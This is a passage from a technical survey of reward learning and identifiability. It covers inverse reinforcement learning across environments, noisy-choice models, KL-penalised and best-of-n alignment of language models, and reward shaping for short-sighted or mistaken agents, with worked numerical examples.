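by the true reward. The constants η and σ depend on the problem and on the kind of randomness in the agents' choices. For small angles, halving the angle makes the bound four times as large.

The constants make this guarantee weak in practice. For the usual bonus for randomness, the bound contains the factor exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward and τ is the weight on the bonus. If R and τ are equal and γ is 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that these are worst-case bounds and that better constants may exist. In their experiment on a windy grid, they learned a reward from one agent in a north wind and one in an east wind, and tested it in a south wind. The reward transferred better when the training winds were stronger,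 which made the angle larger.

They also prove a guarantee for a single observed agent. The loss under new dynamics is at most

(2/η) × max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θ}

where θ is the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and D is the greatest possible distance between two candidate rewards. This doesn't contradict the results showing that arbitrarily small changes in the odds can reverse a choice, because those require arbitrarily large rewards and D limits their size.

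### Where to watch next

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, even where the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily alter the weight of an object but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore developed a method that selects, from a fixed list of dynamics, the one in which to observe the expert next. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert chooses noisily, with a known inverse temperature.

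The method first collects demonstrations under each of the listed dynamics in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights. It then calculates how much another demonstration under each set of dynamics would reveal about the weights that are still uncertain, and picks the most informative set. After the initial warm-up, the worst loss across the listed dynamics falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, apart from logarithmic factors. The length of the list affects the warm-up but not this rate. For dynamics outside the list, there may be a further loss that more demonstrations can't remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the listed dynamics reveal.

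Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a list of 10 dynamics. In some lists, all the dynamics differed from one another to a similar degree. In others, some were nearly interchangeable and some were very unusual. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics after 100 demonstrations.

| How the method chose dynamics | Evenly different list | Unevenly different list |
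|---|---|---|
| Most informative, without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Most informative, after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| The same one every time | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the even list, most of the benefit came simply from using several environments. Choosing them carefully mattered more on the uneven list, because using each environment in turn wastes demonstrations on ones that are nearly the same.

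In another test with 100 mazes, the method without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as taking turns did with 100. The theoretical guarantee covers only the version with a warm-up, which took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

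### When there is only one environment to learn from

An observer who can't watch the agent in any other environment needs another rule for choosing among the remaining candidate rewards. One option is a convention, such as always giving doing nothing a reward of zero. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) take such a convention as given and study how estimation errors carry over from the expert's environment to a new one.

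If the reward is estimated first and then used to plan in the new environment, any error in the estimated reward carries over into the plan. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments together, as a minimax problem. They prove that small errors in fitting the first environment's equations then cancel to first order in the values for the new environment. Errors in the estimated transition probabilities do not cancel in this way.

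They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. When expert data were scarce, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.38 to 6.74. The loss compared to the best policy barely fell, from 0.171 to 0.168, because more accurate values don't necessarily change which action ranks highest. The method also doesn't test the convention itself, so if the true reward for doing nothing varies between states, it can precisely estimate the wrong reward.

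Another option is to average over the candidate rewards. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) look for the policy with the lowest average loss over all rewards in a bounded part of the consistent set. Because expected return is linear in the reward, they can find this policy by planning with the average reward, or centroid. The result depends on which part of the set they average over. They show that the common choice, all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies over others before any data arrive. They instead limit values and advantages, which treats all the relevant policies equally.

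For an optimal expert, the centroid is then 1 for the action the expert takes in each state it visits and 0 for the other actions there. For an expert with a bonus for randomness, it is log π(a|s), after a change of unit and zero point. Finding the centroid takes little data. If an optimal expert visits 20 states, and each trajectory has at least a 10% chance of passing through each one, 60 sufficiently long trajectories give the exact centroid with 95% probability.

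Lazzati and Metelli's simulations used a grid on which the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction in the new environment. In the states the expert had visited, the centroid policy mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions. This amounts to rewarding the actions themselves, as did the reward that kept Fu and colleagues' agent going to the wrong place after the effects of its actions had been swapped. Repeating the actions is reasonable only if the expert cared about them rather than about where they led. Averaging gives a compromise between these two explanations without any evidence about which is right.

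## Noisy choice and penalties for leaving a reference policy

Two reward functions with the same optimal policies can lead to different behaviour even in an environment that never changes. This happens if the agent sometimes picks a suboptimal action, and does so more often when the mistake loses less reward. Researchers often model people this way, and a common method of training language models produces policies of the same form.

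### Two models of a noisy agent

The noisy driver who chose between two roads was Boltzmann-rational with an inverse temperature β of 1. In general, such an agent follows the policy

π(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b))

The sum is over all actions b available in s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. As β grows from zero, the agent goes from choosing at random towards choosing optimally.

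The table shows how often such an agent picks A, B and C when β is 0.5.

| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 = (10, 9, 0) | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.004 |
| R2 = (10, 0, 9) | 0.62 | 0.004 | 0.38 |
| R3 = (10, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Doubled R1 = (20, 18, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00003 |

Someone who watched 20 choices could usually tell the agents with R1, R2 and R3 apart, whereas exact optimisers with these rewards would always choose A. The agent with R1 makes many more mistakes than the agent with R3, but each one loses little reward. Its expected return is 9.58, compared with 9.84 for the agent with R3.

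The other standard model is the maximum-causal-entropy agent, which Cao and colleagues also assumed. It optimises exactly, but at each step it gets a bonus of α times the entropy of its choice. The entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to take one action, and log k if it picks evenly among k actions. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β, but the action values include the bonuses the agent expects later. In a single decision there are no later bonuses, so the two models give the same policy.

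Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy agents can behave differently over several steps. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 2 and finish, or enter a room with three buttons, each of which gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the room is worth 1.8, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 enters 45% of the time. For a maximum-causal-entropy agent with α = 1, the choice among three equally good buttons adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the value of being in the room. Entering is worth 0.9 × 3.1 = 2.8 to this agent, so it enters 69% of the time.

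Skalse and Abate point out that such an agent can therefore favour a suboptimal action, and suggest that this may be a plausible model of people with limited abilities. For example, a traveller who might miss a connection may prefer a slightly slower direct train, because that plan is less sensitive to her mistakes.

### What noisy behaviour reveals

Doubling a reward doesn't change the optimal policies, but it makes a noisy agent choose the best action more often. Doubling R1 raises the probability that the agent picks A from 62% to 73%, the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 1.

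Potential shaping and successor redistribution, by contrast, do not change a noisy agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove for both models that, for a given β or α, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by some combination of these two changes.

The reason is that, as with the driver, the logarithm of the odds between two actions gives the difference in their values:

log π(a|s) − log π(b|s) = β[Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b)]

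If two rewards produce the same policy, all these differences agree. The two sets of action values can then differ only by an amount Φ(s) that is the same for every action in a state. The Bellman equation turns the action values back into average rewards:

E[R'] = [Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)] − γE[V*(s') − Φ(s')] = E[R] + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)

The average rewards therefore differ by potential shaping, and any remaining difference between the reward functions is successor redistribution. The argument also works for the maximum-causal-entropy agent, because subtracting Φ(s) from all its action values in a state s lowers that state's value by Φ(s).

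An observer can therefore learn more about the reward function from a noisy agent than from an optimal one. An observer who knows that β is 0.5 and that the agent picks A, B and C with the probabilities in the first row of the table can work out that A is worth 1 more than B and 10 more than C, which determines R1 up to a constant. From an optimal agent, the observer can learn at most which of the three options are tied for best. The observer can also learn the scale of the reward from the noisy policy, but not from the complete ranking of all policies.

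The scale is only as reliable as the observer's estimate of β. If she believes that β is 1 when it is 0.5, she infers (5, 4.5, 0) instead of (10, 9, 0). Skalse and Abate prove that misjudging β only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant, up to shaping and redistribution, so the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly in the same environment. Misjudging β is also the only error in the Boltzmann-rational model that always preserves this ranking. The corresponding result holds for a misjudged α.

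Other kinds of noise can mislead the observer about everything except the best action. Suppose an agent with R1 picks A 90% of the time and otherwise picks B or C with equal probability. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality correctly infers that A is best, but wrongly concludes that B and C are equally good. An observer who assumes the agent is optimal does worse, because she sees it pick all three options and concludes that they are tied.

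Skalse and Abate prove that the predictions of any continuous model of noise in which the agent takes every action with positive probability must depend on the reward's scale, unless the model predicts the same behaviour for every reward. Suppose such a model gave the same policy for R, R/2, R/4 and so on. These rewards shrink towards zero, so by continuity the model must give that policy for the zero reward too. Since R could be any reward, the model would give that policy for every reward. The argument doesn't apply to exact optimisation, which is not continuous. A is the only optimal choice under any positive multiple of R1, however small, but all three options are optimal under the zero reward.

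The theorems assume that the observer knows the choice probabilities exactly, but a finite record of choices may be far too short to estimate them. With β = 5, an agent with R1 picks B about once in 150 choices and C about twice in 10²² choices, so an observer will never learn how bad C is. With β = 0.01, the agent picks A 34.5% of the time and B 34.2%, and an observer would need about 230,000 choices for the gap between these two frequencies to be twice its sampling error. Noisy behaviour is most informative when mistakes are common but clearly less frequent the more reward they lose.

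### How the gap to the second-best limits the damage

Someone who designs a reward for another agent may not know how noisy that agent's choices are. Wu, Ma and colleagues study this problem in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), with examples from computer security. A defender places decoys in a network to lure an attacker away from real targets. The decoys change the attacker's reward, and the defender's payoff depends on how often the attacker goes for a decoy.

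Wu and colleagues assume that the defender plans for a perfectly rational attacker, but that the attacker actually maximises causal entropy with weight α. If small changes to the decoys would not alter the attacker's best response, the defender is guaranteed at least this fraction of the payoff she planned for:

1 − 2α log k / (b(1 − γ))

Here k is the number of actions, and b is the gap between the attacker's best and second-best returns among deterministic policies.

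The bound depends on b because a noisy agent gives up reward only in exchange for entropy bonuses, which total at most α log k/(1 − γ). Its behaviour is equivalent to a mixture of non-random policies, and each suboptimal one loses at least b. The total weight on suboptimal policies is therefore at most α log k/(b(1 − γ)). The published bound is twice as large.

The choice between A, B and C shows that rewards with the same optimum can give different guarantees. Suppose a designer gets 1 if the agent picks A and 0 otherwise. There is only one decision, so the factor 1 − γ drops out. The gap b is 1 under R1 and R2 and 9 under R3. With α = 0.2, the bound guarantees the designer 0.56 under R1 and R2, and 0.95 under R3. The agent picks A more than 99% of the time in all three cases, so the bound is quite loose. With α = 2, the noise level in the table of choice probabilities, the bound still guarantees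 0.51 under R3, but it is negative under R1 and R2 and so guarantees nothing there.

Wu and colleagues tested two ways of dividing a budget of 4 between two decoys in a simulated network. One method stopped at the first optimal division it found, while the other looked for the optimal division furthest from any tie. Against a perfectly rational attacker who broke ties in the defender's favour, both divisions gave her 0.655. Against an attacker with α = 0.01, the division far from ties still gave her 0.655, but the other gave only 0.446. Reducing α to 0.00001 raised that only to 0.500. When two policies are tied or nearly tied, a tiny amount of noise is enough to determine what the attacker does.

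Distance from a tie doesn't help against a very noisy attacker. On a grid of 36 squares, the defender's payoff fell from 0.433 to about 0.001 under both methods when α was 0.1. This is probably because an entropy bonus, like any per-step bonus, can make it worthwhile never to finish the episode.

### Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

Developers of language models often fine-tune them with a reward learned from people's judgements. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to assign each reply y to a prompt x a number r(x, y). The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers reply y to reply z with probability

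σ(r(x, y) − r(x, z)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u))

This is a Boltzmann-rational choice between two replies with β = 1. As with other noisy agents, we can learn something about how strong people's preferences are from how inconsistent their judgements are. A judge who always picked the better reply would reveal only a ranking. Even noisy comparisons don't reveal a constant added to the reward of every reply to a prompt, because it cancels when one reply's reward is subtracted from the other's.

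The language model is the policy, and each reply counts as a single action. If training simply maximised the reward, the model could lose its fluency or exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over replies from the new policy π, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

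π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The number Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One can check the solution by rewriting the objective as λ log Z(x) minus λ times the divergence of π from this policy. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals this policy.

If the reference policy chooses evenly from a fixed list of replies, the tuned model is a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, its choices also depend on the reference policy's probabilities. Suppose the reference policy picks A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each, and λ is 2. After training with R1, the model picks A 27% of the time and B 73%. After training with R2, it picks C 73% of the time, and after training with R3, it picks A 93% of the time.

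Two rewards give the same tuned model only if, for each prompt x, replacing one with the other multiplies exp(r(x, y)/λ) by the same factor for every reply y that the reference policy can produce. On those replies, the rewards can therefore differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. This is potential shaping for a single decision. Successor redistribution allows no further differences, because each choice of reply has only one possible outcome.

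### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model. It draws n replies from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. It uses only the order of the rewards, so any strictly increasing transformation of the reward leaves the result unchanged.

With the same reference policy and n = 4, best-of-n picks A whenever A is among the four draws, which happens 34% of the time. Under both R1 and R3, it picks B 62% of the time and C 4%. Under R2, it picks C 62% of the time and B 4%.

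For a single decision with deterministic outcomes, the next table shows whether each procedure behaves the same after a change to the reward.

| Procedure | Add a constant per prompt | Double the reward | Replace R1 with R3 | Replace R1 with R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy choice | Same | Different | Different | Different |
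| Training with a KL penalty | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Best of n | Same | Same | Same | Different |

Replacing R1 with R3 widens the gaps between the options but keeps their order, while replacing R1 with R2 also changes the order below the best option. The change in order therefore affects best-of-n but not exact optimisation. However, best-of-n is also unaffected by changes that alter the ranking of random policies.

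This affects how one should measure the quality of a reward model. A common measure is the average squared difference between the learned and the true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to it because doubling the learned reward changes this number but has no effect on best-of-n. They instead count how often the two rewards disagree about which of two typical replies is better. They also judge the resulting policy by its win rate, which is how often its replies beat the reference policy's under the true reward, counting a tie as half a win.

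They prove that best-of-n is optimal by these measures if n is well chosen. Huang and colleagues had earlier found it suboptimal, based on squared error and the average true reward. Both results can be correct because they use different measures. R1 and R3 rank every pair of options the same way, so every policy has the same win rate under both. But picking B instead of A loses 1 under R1 and 9 under R3, so a good win rate guarantees little about the average reward. Sriraman and Block also confirm that best-of-n can exploit errors in the reward model when n is too large.

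### Transforming the reward

Training with a KL penalty depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, so a developer who trusts only the order has to choose a scale. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, were early to ask which increasing transformation is best. They call a reply good if a person would prefer it to some benchmark reply, and aim for a model that produces the replies of the reference policy given that they are good. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying each reply's probability by its probability of being good. A KL penalty with λ = 1 does exactly that if the reward is the logarithm of this probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the transformed reward is

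u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_bench(x))

where r_bench(x) is the reward of the benchmark reply.

The transformation shrinks differences between replies that are already good. Suppose people prefer one reply to the benchmark 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, training on the original reward multiplies the odds of the second reply relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01.

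The transformation also changes the effect of adding two rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that a reply is good in both respects, if the two judgements are independent for a given reply. For example, one reply might beat the benchmark 90% of the time on both counts, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. The original rewards give both replies the same total, but training on the transformed rewards multiplies the probability of the first reply relative to the second by 1.8.

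Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model. For helpfulness, the benchmark was a reward that only 15% of the original model's replies exceeded. For harmlessness, it was the reward for a refusal such as "I can't answer that". At every distance from the reference policy, the transformed reward led to more wins over the original model, according to two evaluation models. The tuned models also relied less on tricks that earned high reward, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

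Three further results from these experiments follow from which changes to the reward affect each procedure. Subtracting the benchmark reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to performance, since it only shifts the rewards for each prompt by a constant. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the benchmark made performance worse, because the constant matters if a nonlinear function is applied afterwards. The transformation improved best-of-n sampling when two rewards were combined. An increasing transformation of a single reward doesn't change which response best-of-n selects, but transforming two rewards before adding them can change the order of the totals.

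### Training for the way the model will be used

Developers can also combine the two procedures by fine-tuning a model and then returning the best of several replies. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) prove that the policy that maximises win rate minus a KL penalty under this combination also maximises a transformed reward minus a KL penalty.

Their method first replaces each reply's reward with the share of the reference policy's replies that it beats, counting ties as half. With the reference policy from the earlier example, the calibrated rewards for A, B and C are 0.95, 0.675 and 0.225 under both R1 and R3. Strictly increasing transformations of the original reward don't change these numbers, so they don't affect training with a KL penalty on the calibrated reward, just as they don't affect best-of-n.

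The second step applies to the calibrated reward, u, a function suited to how people will use the model. If the user will see only the best of four replies, occasional excellent replies matter most, and exp(10u) works well. If an attacker will try a harmful request four times and keep the worst reply, very bad replies matter most, and −exp(−10u) works well. Balashankar and colleagues could find these functions with simple simulations because, in their theory, the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence doesn't depend on the particular reward or reference policy.

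They tested the method on another PaLM 2 model, calibrating it with 100 sampled replies per prompt. With the best of four replies, its win rate was up to 3% higher than the best competing method's on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarising Reddit posts. With the worst of four, it was up to 5% higher on harmlessness. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the replies, and it agreed with human preferences only about 77% of the time. The calibration is also rough, because in theory 100 samples guarantee only that, with 95% probability, all the calibrated rewards for a prompt are within about 0.14 of their true values.

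### When the best proxy is not the true reward

A developer who knows exactly how much a user values each reply may still serve that user better by training on different rewards. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give an example with two possible replies to a political question. The reference policy gives a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With λ = 1, training on these values raises the probability of the neutral reply only to 0.23, for an average value to the user of 1.23. Training on rewards of 0 and 3, which also make the neutral reply the best one, raises its probability to 0.69 and the average value to 1.69.

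Ever larger rewards would push the neutral reply's probability towards 1 but also defeat the purpose of the penalty. Wang, Lin and colleagues therefore require the proxy reward to lie between 0 and a limit B, and ask which proxy gives the user the highest average value. They model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. The developer chooses the proxy first, and the language model responds with the KL-penalised solution.

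The best proxy gives a reward of B to every reply whose true value is above a threshold and 0 to every reply below it. For each prompt, the threshold equals the average true value achieved by the model tuned on this proxy. This is because raising a reply's proxy reward makes that reply more likely and all others less likely, which helps the user if and only if the reply is better than the current average.

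Under this rule, R1, R2 and R3 have different best proxies. With the reference policy that picks A 10% of the time and B and C 45% each, λ = 2, and a limit of B = 1 on the proxy reward, the best proxy is (1, 1, 0) for R1, (1, 0, 1) for R2 and (1, 0, 0) for R3. For R1, (1, 1, 0) achieves an average true reward of 6.14, compared with 6.06 for R1 scaled down to (1, 0.9, 0), even though (1, 1, 0) gives A and B the same reward and so doesn't have the same optimal policies as R1. Under a KL penalty, the best proxy need not share the true reward's optimal policies, and sharing them isn't enough to make a proxy good.

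In practice, Wang, Lin and colleagues smooth the jump at the threshold and estimate its position from 10 sampled replies per prompt. They tested the method by steering two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, during text generation, without retraining them. Across six comparisons, the average reward was 0.10 to 0.32 points higher than when they steered with the original reward. Steering with the original reward had already raised the average by 0.15 to 2.11 points over the unsteered models.

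The same reward model both guided the replies and scored them, so GPT-4 also compared the replies on 300 prompts. It rated the new method's reply as better or equal 67% of the time on average, with individual comparisons ranging from 59% to 75%. Because ties count in the new method's favour, a score above 50% doesn't by itself show that its replies were better.

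## Agents that plan briefly, misjudge the odds or are still learning

Potential shaping and successor redistribution don't affect a noisy agent's behaviour, because they leave the differences between its action values unchanged. This assumes that the agent calculates those values correctly, which requires it to plan far enough ahead, know the transition probabilities and have finished learning. People and machines often don't meet these conditions, and they can then behave differently under two rewards that a noisy but otherwise capable agent would treat alike.

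### Planning a few steps ahead

Suppose an agent adds up the rewards it expects over the next h steps, ignores everything later, takes the first step of the best plan and then plans again. If its reward includes potential shaping, the shaping terms in each plan add up to

γʰΦ(s_h) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₀) is the same for every plan, but γʰΦ(s_h) favours plans that reach a high-potential state after h steps. A similar term appears when a time limit cuts an episode short, but that term shrinks as the limit moves further away. A short-sighted planner always looks h steps ahead, so its term has the same weight, γʰ, in every decision.

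An agent can finish for a reward of 5 or continue for 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. If its state has a potential of 10, finishing earns 5 − 10 = −5 and each step of continuing earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1.

| Steps the agent looks ahead | Finish at once | Continue throughout | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −1.0 | Continue |
| 3 | −5 | −2.7 | Continue |
| 6 | −5 | −4.7 | Continue |
| 7 | −5 | −5.2 | Finish |
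| No limit | −5 | −10 | Finish |

An agent that plans six or fewer steps ahead continues, makes the same calculation after each step, and so never finishes. Under the original reward, even an agent that planned one step ahead would finish at once.

A potential can also make up for a short planning horizon. Suppose that going left at a fork gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while going right gives nothing for two steps and 10 on the third. An agent that looks two steps ahead doesn't see the 10 and goes left. If the two states along the right-hand path have a potential of 5 and the fork has a potential of 0, then with a discount factor of 0.9 going right looks worth 0.9² × 5 = 4.05, so the agent goes right.

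Chess programs use the same idea when they search a few moves ahead and then score the positions they reach. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, prove that scoring the last state of each plan with a function L is equivalent to shaping with the potential L, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. If L is the optimal value function, it exactly replaces the rewards beyond the horizon, so an agent that otherwise calculates correctly acts optimally however short its plans are.

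### Rewards that suit a limited agent

A designer who cares about one reward may therefore do better by giving the agent a different one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tested this idea in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), using rewards that were not limited to potential shaping.

In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. One worm at a time lay at the end of a corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The designer's reward was 1 per worm. From some squares, the bird had to plan eight steps ahead to see a reward, and a bird that planned fewer steps ahead wandered at random there.

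Sorg and colleagues added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c was the number of steps since the bird had last taken that action in that square. They searched for the best weights on worms and the bonus. The bonus encouraged the bird to explore systematically, and at some planning depths it helped at least as much as planning two steps further. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, which acted at random under any reward, and it didn't help a bird that planned eight or more steps ahead, which already acted optimally.

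In the second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit but saw the worm only when both were on the same square.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Random movement | 6.0 |
| Designer's reward | 0.009 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Bird that also remembers where it has looked | 115.3 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. The best reward weighted the bonus almost seven times as heavily as a worm. This bonus isn't potential shaping, and it isn't guaranteed to preserve the designer's optimal policies. As with a KL penalty, the best reward to train on depends on how the agent will use it.

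The 2011 paper compares potentials with unrestricted rewards. If the agent's only limitation is its short plans, the best potential does as well as any other reward. But many planners also estimate values from a few sampled outcomes. This causes errors throughout the plan, while a potential can only adjust the value of the last state.

Sorg and colleagues tested this on random 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits. When the planner sampled only two outcomes per action, unrestricted rewards beat potentials at every planning depth tested and led to nearly optimal behaviour. Longer plans made potentials less useful because the sampling errors added up. An agent with the optimal value function as its potential did better when it planned one step ahead than when it planned three.

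### What a short-sighted agent's choices reveal

An observer can learn about potentials from a short-sighted agent, but she may miss reward differences that change the optimal policy. An agent that looks one step ahead compares only the average immediate rewards of its available actions. In the example of finishing for 5 or continuing for 0, adding 1 to both rewards changes the optimal policy to continuing for ever, but this agent still finishes. More generally, adding any function of the current state to the reward doesn't change a one-step planner's behaviour, even if it chooses noisily.

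A similar problem arises for agents that don't discount later rewards by the same factor at every step. Psychologists often model people as hyperbolic discounters, who give a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures their impatience. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym membership, with k = 1. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home gives 0. Before the agent buys the membership, the plan to buy it and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

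Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways to deal with this conflict. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home and never buys.

Shaping the reward with a discount factor of one half and a potential of 24 in the state after exercising changes the reward for exercising to −16 + 12 = −4 and the reward for enjoying the benefits to 30 − 24 = 6. The plan is then worth −1 − 4/2 + 6/3 = −1, so the resolute and naive agents no longer buy the membership. The shaping terms don't cancel at the start because the 12 has a weight of one half and the 24 a weight of one third. A discount factor of two thirds would make them cancel at the start, but not after the agent has bought the membership.

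Skalse and Abate prove a result about noisy versions of these agents, in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent doesn't weight the next step's reward by exactly γ. Then in nearly every such environment, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in this agent but has different optimal policies for an agent with discount factor γ. Even unlimited data on a hyperbolic discounter can therefore fail to determine which policies would be best for someone who discounted consistently. This is a worst-case result, like the theorems about changed environments.

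### Mistaken beliefs about the odds

An agent with false beliefs about the transition probabilities behaves like a well-informed agent in a different environment. Successor redistribution is only guaranteed to preserve the average reward under the true probabilities, so it can change the average under the probabilities the agent believes in.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence on random events, by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. With n = 2, the driver who has a 0.6 chance of arriving early on the free road believes that the chance is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. One of the rewards considered earlier gives her 5 for arriving early and −5 for arriving late, and another gives her −5 for early and 10 for late. Both make the free road worth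 1 at the real odds. With her mistaken belief, it seems worth 1.9 under the first and −0.4 under the second, so she takes the free road if she likes being early and the toll road if she likes being late.

An optimist's choices depend on how far apart the payoffs are, as well as on their average. In Chan and colleagues' model, the optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the value of that outcome), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose a gamble pays 4 or 0 at even odds, and a safe action pays 3. An agent that knows the odds values the gamble at 2 and takes the safe action. An optimist with ω = 1 believes it will win 98% of the time, values the gamble at 3.9 and takes it. If the gamble paid 2 either way, both agents would value it at 2 and take the safe action.

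Potential shaping doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that makes either mistake. The shaping terms telescope under any fixed dynamics, including dynamics the agent wrongly believes in. For the optimist, shaping lowers the value of every outcome of an action by the same Φ(s), which cancels when the agent rescales the probabilities.

An agent with false beliefs may also do better with a reward that differs from the designer's. In a third experiment by Sorg and colleagues, the grid contained a dark room of two squares that the bird could not tell apart. A bird with the designer's reward kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model of the world predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It ate 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps. With a reward that penalised steps where the model had often been wrong, the bird walked around the room and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000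 steps. The same reward worked well in a grid with a strong fan, where the bird's model was wrong in a different way.

An observer who doesn't know what an agent believes can wrongly attribute its mistakes to its reward. If a driver who hates being late wrongly thinks that the free road is usually slow, she takes the toll road. An observer who assumes that the driver knows the odds may conclude that she dislikes being early. This is a realistic concern, since *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which people chose badly because their beliefs differed from those implied by Bayes' rule.

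### Learning from different starting points

Q-learning is a common method by which agents learn action values from experience. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s', it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in s', and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

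Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. One starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives a shaped reward. The other receives the original reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). After their first step, the term in brackets for the shaped learner is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s', a') − Q₀(s, a)

The second learner gets the same number, because its estimates already include the Φ(s') and Φ(s) that are in the first learner's reward. Both estimates therefore change by the same amount, and Wiewiora proves by induction that this remains true at every later step. The two learners' estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. If both learners choose according to how their estimates differ between actions, as Boltzmann-rational agents do, they choose each action with the same probability.

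Shaping can therefore determine what an agent does before it has learned the right values, and sometimes permanently. For example, a learner might choose between A, B and C under R1 = (10, 9, 0), with estimates that start at zero. It always takes the action with the highest estimate. Its learning rate is 1, so each action's estimate becomes the latest reward for that action. If it tries B first, its estimate for B rises to 9 and it never tries anything else. Shaping R1 with a potential of 20 at the start changes the rewards to (−10, −11, −20). Trying B first then lowers its estimate to −11, so the learner tries the other two actions, whose estimates are still zero, and settles on A. It would also settle on A under R1 if all its estimates started at 20.

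High starting estimates encourage exploration because each action the agent tries returns less than it estimated, so it tries others. Wiewiora points out that in goal-reaching tasks, starting estimates that are too low can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the size of the problem. High starting estimates avoid this in deterministic environments. A poorly chosen potential can therefore slow learning severely without changing the optimal policy.

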